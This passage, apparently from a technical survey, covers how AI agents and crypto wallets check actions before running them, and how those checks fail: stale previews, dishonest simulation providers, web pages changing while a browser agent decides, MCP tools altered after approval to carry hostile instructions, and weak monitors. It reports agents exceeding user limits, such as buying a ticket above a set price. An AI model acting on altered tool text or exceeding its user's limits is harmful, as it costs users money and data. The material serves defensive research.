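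The result also depends on when the test takes place. Cernera and colleagues ran the same tokens through Honeypot.is, a commercial service that simulates trades on the current chain. It identified 856 honeypots, compared with HoneyCheck's 1,492, and rated 221 of the others as low risk. Some creators may have lifted their restrictions after the scheme, while other pools no longer held enough money for a test. The comparison shows that a token can pass today even though nobody could sell it during the scheme. It is not a fair measure of how well Honeypot.is works for buyers, because it tested the tokens long after the schemes took place.

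### Refreshing and dating the preview

Besides a refresh before critical operations, Scam Sniffer recommends refreshing previews regularly, at a rate that suits the chain's block times. If the wallet makes a preview at time *t*₀, the user signs at *t*₁ and the transaction runs at *t*₂, the total gap is

*t*₂ − *t*₀ = (*t*₁ − *t*₀) + (*t*₂ − *t*₁).

Refreshing the preview shortens the time between preview and signature, which was more than 30 seconds in the 2025 theft. Refreshing can help an agent more than a person, because an agent can read the new preview and sign within a second.

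A delay remains after the user signs, because the transaction has to travel through the network and wait for a block. On Ethereum this usually takes several seconds, and it can take much longer if the fee is too low. Even if the transaction gets into the next block, other transactions may run before it. WalletProbe found this weakness in all ten simulators it tested.

*OMNIINTENT* (2026) describes a checker that tries to predict the next block by filling it with pending transactions, sorted by the fee they offer. It then groups related transactions, generates random variations and simulates the user's transaction in each. If the transaction succeeds in most of them, the system executes it. Otherwise, it warns the user.

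This gives a better picture of ordinary trading than one simulation on the latest block. If an exchange rate is moving quickly, the runs will show it. But the share of successful runs is not the probability that a transaction is safe, because an attacker doesn't choose at random. If one run in twenty ends in a large loss, somebody may be trying to bring about that one. The checker also cannot include a transaction that nobody has sent yet.

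Scam Sniffer also advises showing the time and block number of each preview. This would have warned the victim that the preview was old, but age is a poor measure of whether a preview is wrong, because a contract can change within seconds or stay the same for a day. An agent could instead check whether any value the transaction reads has changed since the preview. That would avoid many unnecessary warnings, although a value could still change after the last check.

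### Letting previews and signatures expire

A wallet can make a preview expire after a set time. Scam Sniffer suggests prominent warnings once a preview passes a certain age. The limit is hard to choose because people need time to read the preview. A one-minute limit might not have prevented the 2025 theft, since the change came about 30 seconds before the signature. A one-block limit would probably have forced a new preview, but would give a person about 12 seconds to understand each one. Agents can work with much shorter limits than people can.

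A signed transaction can still execute after its preview expires. An ordinary Ethereum transaction has no expiry date and can wait until the network includes it or the user replaces it. An ordinary Solana transaction refers to a recent block and becomes invalid when that block is too old. OtterSec's *Solana multisig security* puts this limit at two minutes, which prevents someone from holding a signed transaction until next week but still leaves time for the state to change.

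Solana also lets users avoid the limit with a durable nonce, a stored value that replaces the recent block and keeps a signed transaction valid indefinitely. A durable nonce is useful when several people need time to sign, but it can also defeat the protection. The security company BlockSec (2026) reports that an attacker persuaded two of the five council members who controlled the trading platform Drift to sign harmful transactions in advance. The attacker used the signatures on 1 April 2026, and Drift lost about $285.3 million. The signers seem to have misunderstood what they were approving, so a more recent preview might not have helped, but an expiry date would have limited how long the attacker could wait to use the signatures.

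OtterSec recommends that groups first make sure that no signer has a durable nonce account. One member then signs and submits a transaction, and the group waits two minutes and checks the chain for anything unexpected before the next member signs. If an attacker has tricked a member into signing a different transaction, that signature either expires or appears on the chain before the others sign.

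### Warning about contracts that can change

A wallet can also warn the user that a contract's behaviour could change after the preview. Such a warning remains useful after the user signs, because it describes what could happen later as well as what the simulation found. Scam Sniffer recommends blocklisting known phishing contracts and warning users about suspicious ones, though a blocklist cannot include a contract nobody has reported yet.

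Most useful contracts can change. An exchange's prices move with each trade, and USDC's issuer can block an address. Cernera and colleagues point out that honest projects often disable trading until an initial sale has ended. If a wallet warned about every function that could restrict a user, people would soon ignore the warnings, but warning only about restrictions already in force would miss those that an owner imposes later.

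As with Bishop and Dilger's files, the risk depends on who can make the change and how much it could cost. A contract whose price moves with public trades is less worrying than one whose anonymous owner can stop all sales. An agent could refuse to use the second contract unless its user trusts the owner, but it would be refusing because the owner has the power to stop sales, and the simulation could not show whether the owner would use that power.

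### False answers from the simulation provider

A preview can be false even if the contract behaves the same way in both runs and nothing changes between them, because the wallet may get the preview from someone else. MetaMask, for example, runs simulations on its own central server. *Trust minimized transaction simulation using state proofs*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, explains that many wallets rely on a separate simulation service, which typically gets its data from a node provider, a company that keeps a copy of the chain and supplies data from it on request.

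If one of these companies is dishonest, or an attacker has broken into it, the user may see an invented result. In the proposal's example, Bob's preview shows a gift of 50,000 USDC to a charity, but the transaction sends his whole balance to a thief. Refreshing the preview from the same provider can repeat the false result.

Attackers have already exploited false answers about blockchain data, although not in this exact form. LayerZero Labs' *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026) describes the theft of about $292 million from a bridge, a service that moves tokens between blockchains. LayerZero Labs ran the bridge's only verifier, which confirmed messages from one chain before another released tokens. Attackers altered two of the company's groups of nodes to give false data to the verifier but correct data to monitoring tools, much as in cloaking. They also overloaded an outside provider, so the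 verifier was left with only the altered nodes and approved a forged message.

Onchain Diary's *Electrum 4.8.3* reports a smaller case from October 2026 involving Electrum, a Bitcoin wallet that gets its data from servers. A malicious server replaced a pending payment with one to the attacker, and the wallet displayed the replacement. When the owner tried to raise the fee, they signed the attacker's payment. Two users reported the flaw, and one of them lost money. The new version verifies the signatures on transactions that a server supplies.

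The proposal for Ethereum also replaces trust with verification. It uses a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint that would in practice be impossible to match with different data. Each Ethereum block contains a state root, one fingerprint for the chain's entire state. In a simplified version with four values, the root is

*R* = *H*(*H*(*h*₁, *h*₂), *H*(*h*₃, *h*₄)),

where *H* is the hash function and *h*₁ to *h*₄ are the fingerprints of the values. To prove the first value, a provider sends it along with *h*₂ and *H*(*h*₃, *h*₄). The wallet calculates *R* from these and compares it with the root in the block. If the provider has altered the value, the two won't match. Ethereum's real structure is much larger, but a proof still needs only a small part of it.

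The wallet first queries a provider for a list of the accounts and stored values the transaction will read. It then requests the state root of the same block from several providers and stops if the roots differ. If they match, it obtains a proof for each value and runs the transaction on the user's own device, so the user doesn't have to trust anyone else's simulation.

One reader asked why the wallet shouldn't compare simulations of the transaction from several providers. The reply was that few providers openly offer the detailed simulations this would need, while many offer proofs. Providers could also agree without having run the transaction correctly.

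The method still assumes that the providers are not all colluding or using the same compromised source. Another reader, describing a system called Colibri, suggested checking the root against signatures from the participants who maintain Ethereum. An attacker would then have to defeat the network's agreement process rather than the few providers the wallet chose to ask.

Requiring every provider to agree also lets one failure stop the preview. Honest providers can briefly disagree when one follows a block that the network later discards, so the proposal's claim that they have no legitimate reason to disagree is slightly overstated. The KelpDAO theft is still a reason to accept the inconvenience. If the verifier had refused to continue without the outside provider, the overload would have delayed messages instead of helping the attackers.

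A provider could also give accurate proofs for an incomplete list of values. The proposed defence is to check after the local run that the transaction read only values on the verified list, but the first version did not include this check.

State proofs do not stop a contract from detecting a simulation, or the state from changing after the preview. In the discussion under *Trust minimized transaction simulation using state proofs*, the method's proponents acknowledge that they verify the state at block *N*, while the transaction runs some blocks later. They therefore use the method with accounts that can also enforce conditions during execution.

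## Web pages, data and tools that change after an agent has checked them

A blockchain changes only when a new block arrives, so a wallet can at least tell which block its preview used. A web page can change at any moment, and it usually has no version number or fingerprint that would reveal the change. A browser agent works from a record of the page, such as a screenshot or a text list of its elements, which can go out of date as soon as the agent makes it.

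### The seconds an agent spends deciding

A browsing agent repeatedly observes a page, decides what to do and acts. A language model makes the decisions, which takes most of the time. Jiang and colleagues put one round of reasoning at 5 to 15 seconds, during which the page keeps running scripts, loading advertisements and refreshing prices.

Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, studied an agent that operates a whole desktop from screenshots, and measured the time between each screenshot and the resulting click or keystroke. Over ten tasks, this delay averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. People also take time to decide, but they keep looking at the screen while they think, whereas the agent has only the earlier screenshot.

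Jiang and colleagues turn this into a formal condition. Let *s*_c be the state of the page when the agent checks it and *s*_u the state when the agent uses what it learned. Bind(*a*, *s*) is, as before, the concrete thing that action *a* refers to in state *s*. The agent is vulnerable when

*s*_c ≠ *s*_u and Bind(*a*, *s*_c) ≠ Bind(*a*, *s*_u).

The second half implies the first, because an action can't refer to two different things in the same state. A subscription box that slides over the "continue" button is enough to satisfy both.

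### Ten agents on fourteen changing pages

To test agents against this condition, Jiang and colleagues built nine web pages that change on a fixed schedule while the agent is deciding. On three, the layout changes, for example when an advertisement loads late and moves an item. On four, the layout stays the same but the data changes, as when a plane ticket rises from $500 to $700, above the user's $600 limit. On the remaining two, a one-time login code or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep programs out) expires before the agent submits it.

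They added five cases on real sites: the rotating promotions on the eBay and Amazon homepages, live prices on Yahoo Finance and CoinMarketCap, and a Google Sheets document that several people edit at once.

All ten open-source agents in the study failed on at least one kind of change. Seven failed all fourteen cases. The other three, Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use, passed the five layout cases but failed the nine that involved data or expiry. In total, the agents failed in 125 of the 140 combinations of agent and case.

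The constructed pages were designed to change at the worst possible moment, so these figures don't measure how often browsing agents fail in ordinary use. The failures also differ in seriousness. On the two live-price sites, an agent failed if it reported a price that had since been updated, and most people reading a share price aloud would fail the same test. An expired login code stops the agent from finishing its task but doesn't lose the user any money. However, every agent in the study bought a $700 ticket despite a $600 limit, which is a real loss.

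### Clicking on a place or on an element

The three agents that withstood layout changes click by naming an element in the page's underlying structure, such as a particular button. If the button has moved, the click follows it, and if the button has gone, the action usually fails instead of landing on something else. The other agents click on a position on the screen, so if a subscription box moves over that position, the box receives the click. A file descriptor protects a Unix program in much the same way as naming an element protects an agent.

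The outcome here depends on how the agent acts, rather than how it sees the page. Midscene, an agent that reads the page's structure but clicks on positions, failed every layout case.

Naming the element doesn't help when a price changes, because the "buy" button is the same but commits the user to a different amount. To guard against this, the agent would have to make the price part of the action, as in "buy this kettle for at most $40", but an ordinary shop's button doesn't accept conditions.

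### Validate, then act

The obvious remedy is to check the page again just before acting. Jiang and colleagues built this into an agent using two standard browser features, one that reports changes to a page's elements and text and one that reports changes in the elements' size. The software records these changes while the model is deciding and checks the record immediately before the action. If the record is empty, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the software cancels it and alerts the user.

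They tested this on OpenAI's sample browsing agent, which had failed all fourteen cases, and ran each case ten times. With the check, the agent failed none of them. The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each round. Instructing the model to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference, as one would expect, since a careful model still works from an old observation.

The check and the click remain two separate operations, about 0.13 seconds apart, and the page can change between them. If the agent would otherwise have spent ten seconds deciding, the gap is about 77 times shorter than before. A simple model gives an idea of the remaining risk. Suppose the time the agent takes is spread evenly between *A* and *B* seconds, and the gap lasts *w* seconds. A single change timed in advance then falls into the gap with a probability of at most

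*w* / (*B* − *A*).

If the gap lasts 0.13 seconds and the agent takes 10 to 15 seconds, a change has a 2.6% chance of falling into the gap. The measured rate was lower, at five in 2,000 trials (0.25%) with changes timed within that range. A hostile page also can't improve its chances by changing repeatedly, because any change that comes too early sets off the check.

The check detects only changes that reach the browser. If a shop raises the price in its database and doesn't refresh the page, the check records no change and the purchase goes ahead. A login code can also expire on the server without changing the page.

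Xu found a related weakness in a desktop defence that, before every action, compares the screen and the list of open windows with their earlier state. The defence stopped all 180 trials in which the screen or the list of windows changed, but almost none of those in which a web page changed without looking different. Monitoring inside the page could reveal some of those changes, but it would miss a window that another program opens on top of the browser. An agent that works across a whole desktop therefore needs both kinds of check.

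### Pages that never stand still

A rule that cancels an action after any change will often interrupt an agent on a page that updates frequently. If the page has a countdown that changes every second, an agent that needs ten seconds to decide would hardly ever be allowed to act. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that refreshed advertisements and other harmless updates can cause unnecessary pauses, but they did not measure how often. Their test counted a cancelled action as a success for the defence, so the perfect score doesn't show how many tasks the agent completed.

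Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured this drawback in a database where they could decide exactly which changes were harmful. In one of their examples, an agent plans to put a new snapshot of some data into service because it has passed validation. Before the agent does so, someone may add an audit note to the record, or the validation may fail. Either event gives the record a new version number, but only the failed validation is harmful.

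They tested three rules on sixteen operations of this kind, such as restarting a job or granting somebody access. The database applied each rule as part of the write, which leaves no gap between the check and the write. None of the rules allowed a harmful write under the conditions the researchers had listed in advance. The researchers then added five hazards that were not on the list, including an approval that expired and a quota that ran out.

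| The write stops if | Harmless changes that stopped it | Unlisted hazards missed |
|---|---|---|
| anything tracked across the system has changed | 100% | 2 of 5 |
| the record has a new version number | 80% | 2 of 5 |
| a listed safety condition no longer holds | 0% | 5 of 5 |

The exact percentages depend on the mix of changes in the test. The version rule stopped 80% of the harmless changes because that share were changes to the record, and the rule stops all of those and no others. But the trade-off would arise anywhere. A rule that reacts to every change interrupts a lot of legitimate work, while a rule that checks only what matters depends on how well someone has listed what matters.

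That list is short enough for an agent buying a kettle to check just before pressing the button. If something else near the button has changed, looking at the page again is more sensible than giving up.

The explanation an agent receives after being stopped also greatly affects whether it repeats the unsafe action. Zheng and colleagues stopped four small open models when an action had become unsafe and recorded whether they tried it again. The models repeated the action in 48.2% of cases when they were told only that the version had changed and were given a copy of the data that could itself be out of date. That fell to 1.6% when they were told which condition had failed and what the current value was.

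A version check should use a version number recorded by the surrounding software, not one recalled by the model. When the model had to state which version it had read, 4.9% of decisions led to a harmful write. Some models gave a wrong number that happened to match the version after the change. When the software kept the number, the same test produced no harmful writes.

### From one tool call to the next

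For agents that work through tools instead of web pages, the gap between checking and acting falls between tool calls. Lilienthal and Hong studied tasks from AgentDojo, a set of tests in which agents handle banking, Slack messages, travel and office work. They went through the correct sequence of calls for each of the 66 ordinary tasks that needed at least two. In 56 of these tasks, a later call depended on something staying the same after an earlier call had read it.

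This 85% counts opportunities. Nobody attacked the agents, and a bank balance or calendar seldom changes in the second or two between calls. But the figure shows that the pattern is normal in the work people give to agents, so a defence can't simply forbid it.

The researchers tried three defences. One rewrote the user's request to steer the agent away from checking first and acting later. This reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53, probably because the requests were so specific that the agent had little choice of tools.

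Another was a monitor that stops the agent before a risky pair of calls. To set it up, the language model GPT-4o used the tool descriptions to classify every ordered pair by whether the second call could depend on a stale result from the first. The monitor detected 25% of the vulnerable cases in the correct sequences but only 14% in the agent's own plans. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.62 and 0.57.

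The result was poor because whether two calls form a dangerous pair depends on the task, and a tool's description doesn't include the task. Suppose an agent lists the day's meetings and then creates a new one. If the user asked for a meeting in the first free hour, the second call depends on the first. If the user asked for a summary of the day and, separately, a meeting at three o'clock, it doesn't. The researchers had the request and the plan when they labelled the cases by hand, but the monitor had only the tool descriptions.

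The third defence fuses two calls into a single tool, which runs both without going back to the model in between. In the Slack tests, this cut the average gap between the calls from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. The data isn't locked, so another program can still change it during that gap. The model also can't use the first result to decide on the second call. That is fine for "book the room if it is free", where a simple rule can replace the model's judgement, but not for "read my messages and answer the urgent ones".

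With all three defences in place, the share of runs that contained a vulnerable sequence fell only from 12% to 8%. The researchers labelled 85% of tasks vulnerable, so the 12% must count something different. If each task ran once, the drop was from about eight runs to about five. The fusing tool also depends on the monitor to find the pairs worth fusing, so it can't fuse pairs that the monitor misses.

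### Tools that an owner approves once

In these studies the agent acts within seconds of the check, but an agent's owner may have checked a tool months before the agent uses it. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviewed 39 works and attributed both cases to one root cause: "authorization is checked once and trusted forever". He found that researchers studying stale checks and those studying altered tools did not cite each other, although a defence against one problem might also work against the other.

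Most of the evidence on altered tools concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems (Granados, 2026). An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent, and it can run on the user's computer or online. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) describes the usual arrangement: the server publishes each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a definition of the inputs it accepts, the user approves the tool, and the agent then calls it on the user's behalf.

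An agent reads a tool's description to learn when and how to use the tool, so whoever can edit the description can influence the agent. In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs warned that a server could change a description after the user had approved it. In its demonstration, a server offered a tool that gave a random fact of the day, then changed the tool's description to include hostile instructions.

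*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, calls this a rug pull. It also uses the term for cases where the program behind a tool changes but the description stays the same, or where a connection starts to lead to a different server. It attributes the problem to the protocol having no built-in way to verify that a tool is still the one the user approved.

Tools can also come with claims about their own behaviour, such as that they only read data. The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog says these claims are only hints, and software connecting to a server must treat them as untrusted by default.

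### The email tool that began to copy every message

The best-known real case is a package called postmark-mcp, which let agents send email through the Postmark service. An unrelated developer had put this copy of Postmark's own library on npm, a public collection of software packages. Koi Security, the company that exposed it, found that versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked as they should. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent the developer a blind copy of every outgoing email. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the package was described as the first malicious MCP server found in the wild, and that the developer later deleted it.

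An owner who tested version 1.0.15 and found it harmless was right. This was state drift, because the program did not detect that it was being tested. After the update, a single test email would have revealed the extra recipient to anyone who inspected the outgoing message. But software often updates itself, and few owners repeat a test when they have no reason to think anything has changed.

ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the package's first upload to 15 September 2025 and the harmful version to 17 September, so the fifteen or so clean versions came out within two days. The case is often described as trust built up and then betrayed, but people probably trusted the copied name more than the package's record. Checking who had published the package would have been useful from the first day.

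The harm is hard to estimate. The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* reported 1,500 downloads a week, and the email company Paubox reported a total of 1,643 before the package disappeared. Those counts include the clean versions and may include repeat downloads by the same person. But a single installation in a busy company could have leaked thousands of messages, including invoices and password resets.

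### Pinning a version

An owner can pin a tool, which means installing one exact version and refusing any other until somebody decides to change it. Pinning postmark-mcp at 1.0.15 would have protected its users, since the public vulnerability record, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), dates the malicious behaviour from 1.0.16. But security fixes also arrive as updates, so a pinned tool keeps its old flaws.

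Pinning fixes the program but not the online services it calls, which can change without a new version number. *ProbeID* (2026) describes an experiment that repeatedly sent the same requests to tools on 16 MCP servers over 77 days. Seven tools' responses drifted, although no server's reported version changed. Nothing suggests that these changes were hostile, and many tools exist to fetch data that changes.

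When a server runs online, the user has no copy to pin, and the operator can replace the program at any time. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry as of August 2026. Among the 8,900 with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed what they advertised, and 40.6% had done so silently, changing a description or destination but keeping the same identifiers. In 370 cases (4.2%), the server's address had moved to a different host under the same registered name, and the protocol does not notify existing users of such a move.

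Most of those moves may just be changes of hosting company. Kraishan found that servers with silent changes had nearly three times the odds of a serious security finding, but this evidence is limited because the findings came from an automated scanner, and only 56% of the ones he checked by hand were real. Program size may also explain part of the link, since larger programs produced more findings and may change more often.

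It is impossible to tell from the registry whether a tool has changed, because none of its 72,606 version records contains the tools' definitions.

### Asking again when a tool changes

When the owner approves a tool, the agent's software can store a hash, or fingerprint, of the tool's definition and ask the owner again if the hash changes, which the registry does not do. Ameur and colleagues looked at eight programs that connect to MCP servers or scan them, and found none that asks again when a tool starts to accept more inputs, although they could not determine the behaviour of two.

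Such a change can matter even when it looks like routine maintenance. A server called Desktop Commander has a tool that runs commands on the user's computer. In version 0.1.34, the agent could supply a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 also let it choose the shell, the program that interprets the command. Every earlier request still worked, so a developer would call the update compatible. But the owner may have written a rule about which commands are safe with one particular shell in mind.

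Asking an owner to approve every change to a tool would produce many requests. Ameur and colleagues compared successive versions of 39 real servers, 604 releases in all, and counted how often different rules would have required an owner to re-approve an existing tool.

| The owner is asked when | Requests for approval |
|---|---|
| anything in the definition changes | 2,004 |
| the definition of the inputs changes | 1,197 |
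| the inputs may allow something new | 645 |
| requests that used to work would fail | 617 |

Almost all of the 2,004 requests came from servers that outside developers had written, about eight per update. The rule that looks only for broken requests triggers far less often, but on the wrong changes. It would have silently accepted 412 changes that widened a tool's inputs, at least 76 of which gave the agent new control over what the tool acted on, where it sent data or how it ran. The researchers' own rule triggers when the inputs may allow something new, and it catches these changes with only slightly more requests.

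Even so, owners would face frequent interruptions. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPEvol-Bench*, found that 515 MCP servers had modified or dropped 54.6% of their original tools. An owner who keeps seeing harmless changes will probably start to approve them unread. Reviewing only the servers that have changed before would take less effort, but *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), which followed a registry for 89 days, shows that this misses changes elsewhere. It recommends tying each approval to the exact content and also checking all servers at regular intervals.

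Owners could also compare what they receive with what others receive. Under the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a server's list of tools must no longer vary between connections. A server that shows one customer a special version, as a cloaked website would, now breaks the rules, but someone still has to compare the lists to notice.

None of these methods detects a change to a tool that leaves its definition the same. Ameur and colleagues included one in their staged tests, and it got past every rule, even the one triggered by any change to the definition. The extra line in postmark-mcp was probably such a change, since it altered the program's code and did not require a new description. If the tool ran on the user's own computer, a fingerprint of the program file would have exposed the change, but every update would then need a review. If a tool runs online, the owner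 has no file to compare and can only send another test email from time to time.

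## How agents rehearse their actions and what a clean result proves

An agent can rehearse sending an email by sending a test message with the real tool, which has almost no consequences. It can't rehearse most actions this way, because it can't take back an order, a payment or a deletion, so it uses a stand-in. The main kinds of stand-in differ in how much of the environment is real and in who supplies the response to the agent's action.

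| Kind of rehearsal | What is real | What is invented | Who supplies the answer | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model imagines the result | The page or files the agent has already read | The outcome | The model | State drift, delayed harm, wrong guesses |
| The agent runs the action on a copy | The program and the copied data | The copy's surroundings | The program, as it runs | Recognition, state drift, delayed harm |
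| The service offers a dry run | The service's rules and current data, if it is honest | Values it would create only in a live run | The service | Recognition without any detection, state drift, delayed harm |
| A simulator runs a transaction and a model reads the outcome | The contract's code and stored values | Details of the next block | The simulator, then the model | Recognition, state drift, delayed harm, misreading |

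### Imagining the result

*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes WebDreamer, a web agent that predicts the effects of possible actions before choosing one. The agent lists a few possible actions on the current page, and a language model briefly describes what each would change. A model then scores each predicted result 1 if the task would be complete, 0.5 if it would be on track and 0 if it would have gone wrong. The agent carries out the action with the highest average score.

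On 100 tasks on real websites, this raised the completion rate from 26% to 37%. Looking two or three steps ahead helped less than looking one step ahead, because the model began to simulate clicks on things that weren't on the simulated page.

WebDreamer rehearses an action by having a language model predict its result. It sends nothing to the site during this step, so the site can't detect the rehearsal. But the prediction is based on what the page shows. If placing an order also opens a subscription that the page doesn't mention, the model will probably predict an ordinary purchase. It could make the same mistake with a smart contract whose harmful function is named "Claim". The site may also have shown the agent a special page before the rehearsal began, in which case the model bases its prediction on the wrong page.

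Later systems use predictions to stop dangerous actions. *SeerGuard* (2026) does this for agents that operate a phone. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) has a model predict both the immediate effect of an action and its effect on the rest of the task, then compares these predictions with a list of safety rules. If the predicted risk is too high, the agent receives an explanation and has to propose a different action. In the paper's example, an agent changes a computer's main version of Python to get one project running. The project works, but other programs that needed the old version break.

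With SafePred, an agent built on the older model GPT-4o followed the rules in 99% of tasks on one benchmark, up from 87%, and in 97.6% on another, up from 54.8%. The results for long-term risks are harder to interpret, because the unprotected agent already complied in 93.2% of those tasks and a general safety instruction raised that to 100%. Prediction helped there by letting the agent stay safe while still completing some tasks. It completed 35% of them with SafePred, compared with only 2.3% with the safety instruction.

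Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested the approach on four newer models. In digital office work, blocking actions whose forecast was bad raised the safety score of all four, by 2.7 to 10.1 points out of 100, but used about six times as much text processing. In simulated household tasks, the share of tasks completed safely rose for one model and fell for the other three. When the agents could choose whether to consult the forecast, they did so in fewer than half of the office tasks, and two of the four became less safe.

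Much of the benefit seems to have come from the blocking itself. When the researchers kept each verdict but replaced its explanation with unrelated text, one model's safety score rose by another 3.5 points, while its completion score fell by 10.5 points. When they reversed the verdicts, its safety score reached 90.1 but its completion score dropped to 13.7. An agent that does almost nothing breaks few rules, so a safety score means little without the completion score.

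Several models also detected fewer risks when they had to look beyond the next action, as they would need to do to catch delayed harm. Their overall accuracy stayed fairly stable, but most actions are harmless, so a model can miss many dangerous ones and still be right most of the time.

A model can also simulate the whole environment. To train an agent, *Democratizing Tool Learning* (2026) uses a language model to simulate every tool the agent calls and make up the results, including error messages. ToolEmu used the same idea earlier to look for unsafe behaviour. *CONTRA* (2026) creates stand-in tools that execute nothing but have names and descriptions meant to convince the agent that they are real. Such a rehearsal can reveal that an agent would email a customer list to a stranger, but it provides no evidence about any particular website or contract because the agent doesn't interact with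 real ones.

### Running the action on a copy

Instead of guessing what an action will do, an agent can run it on a copy of whatever the action would change. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents YoloFS, a file system built for this purpose. When an agent runs a command, the command really executes, but YoloFS keeps its changes separate from the original files. The agent then receives a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted, and can undo those changes. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and accepts or discards them.

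The researchers prepared eleven small projects in which a routine command, such as one that checks code for errors, secretly deleted or overwrote files. Without YoloFS, the programming agent Claude Code let the damage happen in ten projects and asked the user first in one. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight.

In the other three, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. One script copied a project's source code to another folder and then deleted the original, which the agent took for a normal part of deployment. The user could still have rejected the change. But these cases show that even without any recognition, state drift or delay, a rehearsal can accurately list harmful changes and the agent can still misjudge them.

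State drift is less of a problem here than in a wallet preview, because accepting the changes keeps the files the command already produced instead of running it again. Delayed harm is still possible, since a newly installed program may do nothing until next month. A command could also still recognize the trial. None of the eleven commands tried to detect YoloFS, so the test does not measure how well YoloFS would handle one that did. YoloFS also covers only files, so an email that a command sends during the trial really goes out.

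Copying an agent's state used to be slow, but Rashidi's review describes a system called DeltaBox that saves and restores it within a few milliseconds by recording only what has changed. This is fast enough for an agent to save its state before every action. The same review cites a benchmark in which capable models found and exploited known weaknesses in containers, the isolated environments that many agents run in. A rehearsal in a badly configured container can therefore have real effects.

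### Asking the service for a dry run

An agent can't copy a service that runs on someone else's computers, but the service may offer its own dry run. Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, offers one. Its *APIServer dry-run and kubectl diff* (2019) explains that a trial on the user's own computer is not enough, because the server checks some names that the user's computer can't and may fill in or change settings before applying a request.

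Knative's *Validating Resource Using Server-Side Dry Run* describes a dry run in which the user sends the actual request to the server, marked as a trial. The server applies its usual defaults and checks but doesn't save the result. This is a good way to catch mistakes because the same server will handle the live request under the same rules.

The mark also identifies the request to the server as a rehearsal. Even honest software needs this information, because without it the software might carry out the request for real. Kubernetes can call webhooks, which are extensions written by other programmers, and some of these have side effects. The Kubernetes design proposal *KEP-576* therefore requires each webhook to declare whether it supports dry runs, and the server rejects any dry run that would call an unsupported webhook.

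Marking a request as a dry run works well when the same company runs the service and the agent. A hostile service could approve every marked request and treat the real one differently, and the mark would save it from having to detect the rehearsal. The user has to trust the dry-run result, just as they have to trust a tool's claim that it only reads data. Where the user needs a guarantee, the Model Context Protocol blog recommends a sandbox or limits on network access, which don't depend on such claims being true.

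### Letting language models read a simulation

Transaction simulation computes the outcome, so neither the agent nor the contract's owner has to make it up, but somebody has to interpret it. *DeepTx* (Liu, Li and Li, 2025) uses language models for this. The system simulates the proposed transaction and records which contracts it calls, which tokens move and which stored values change. It adds information about the fee, the code of the web page that proposed the transaction, and any matches on lists of known scams. Several models then rate the transaction as safe, suspicious or malicious. If their ratings differ, each model is given the others' answers and rates the transaction again. If the ratings still differ after three rounds, the system takes a vote weighted by each model's confidence.

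DeepTx detected an average of 89% of twelve phishing transactions over three runs. Without the web page and the scam lists, it detected only 22%. The models had the simulation in both setups, so these results suggest that the simulation contributed much less than the web page and scam lists did.

Even the 89% may overstate DeepTx's performance on new scams. Seven of the twelve cases came from Scam Sniffer's database and archived phishing sites, and the scam lists DeepTx checks also draw on Scam Sniffer, so DeepTx may have caught some cases by looking them up. The test also included only two legitimate transactions, too few to estimate how often DeepTx raises false alarms.

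Voting between models can correct one model's careless reading of a simulation, but not a false simulation. If a contract detects the simulator and shows a false gain, every model receives the same false result.

### What a pass is worth

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a target is harmful after it has passed a rehearsal. The target may be a website, a program or a contract. Let *p* be the share of targets that are harmful, *q* the share of harmful targets that pass, and *h* the share of honest targets that pass. Then

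P(harmful | pass) = *pq* / [*pq* + (1 − *p*)*h*].

Honest targets sometimes fail too, for example because a price changed or a page loaded slowly. Suppose 2% of targets are harmful and 97% of honest ones pass. Of 10,000 targets, 200 are harmful and 9,800 are honest, and 9,506 of the honest ones pass. How much a pass proves depends on *q*.

| Share of harmful targets that pass | Harmful targets among those that pass | Risk after a pass |
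|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | about 0.1% |
| 60% | 120 | about 1.2% |
| 100% | 200 | about 2.1% |

If 5% of harmful targets pass the rehearsal, a clean result cuts the risk from 2% to about a nineteenth of that. If 60% pass, it cuts the risk by less than half. If they all pass, the risk rises slightly above 2%, because the rehearsal screens out only harmless targets.

Overall accuracy barely reflects this difference. The rehearsal that misses 5% of harmful targets gives the right verdict on 97.0% of all targets, and the one that misses 60% is right on 95.9%. A buyer would see a gap of about one percentage point, although a pass from the second leaves twelve times as much risk. Buyers should therefore ask what share of harmful targets a pre-execution check lets through, and how the seller measured that share.

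Even with the better rehearsal, 190 harmful targets and 294 honest ones fail, so about three in five failures are false alarms. An agent can reasonably stop and look more closely after a failure, but the failure doesn't prove an attack.

The value of *q* varies with the type of target and the rehearsal, so no single figure holds for agents in general. Counts of evasive techniques are only a rough guide to it because many of the techniques fail. In the test without page data or scam lists, DeepTx missed 78% of cases. If the other illustrative figures stayed the same, a pass from such a check would lower the risk only from 2% to 1.6%.

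### When five passes are no better than one

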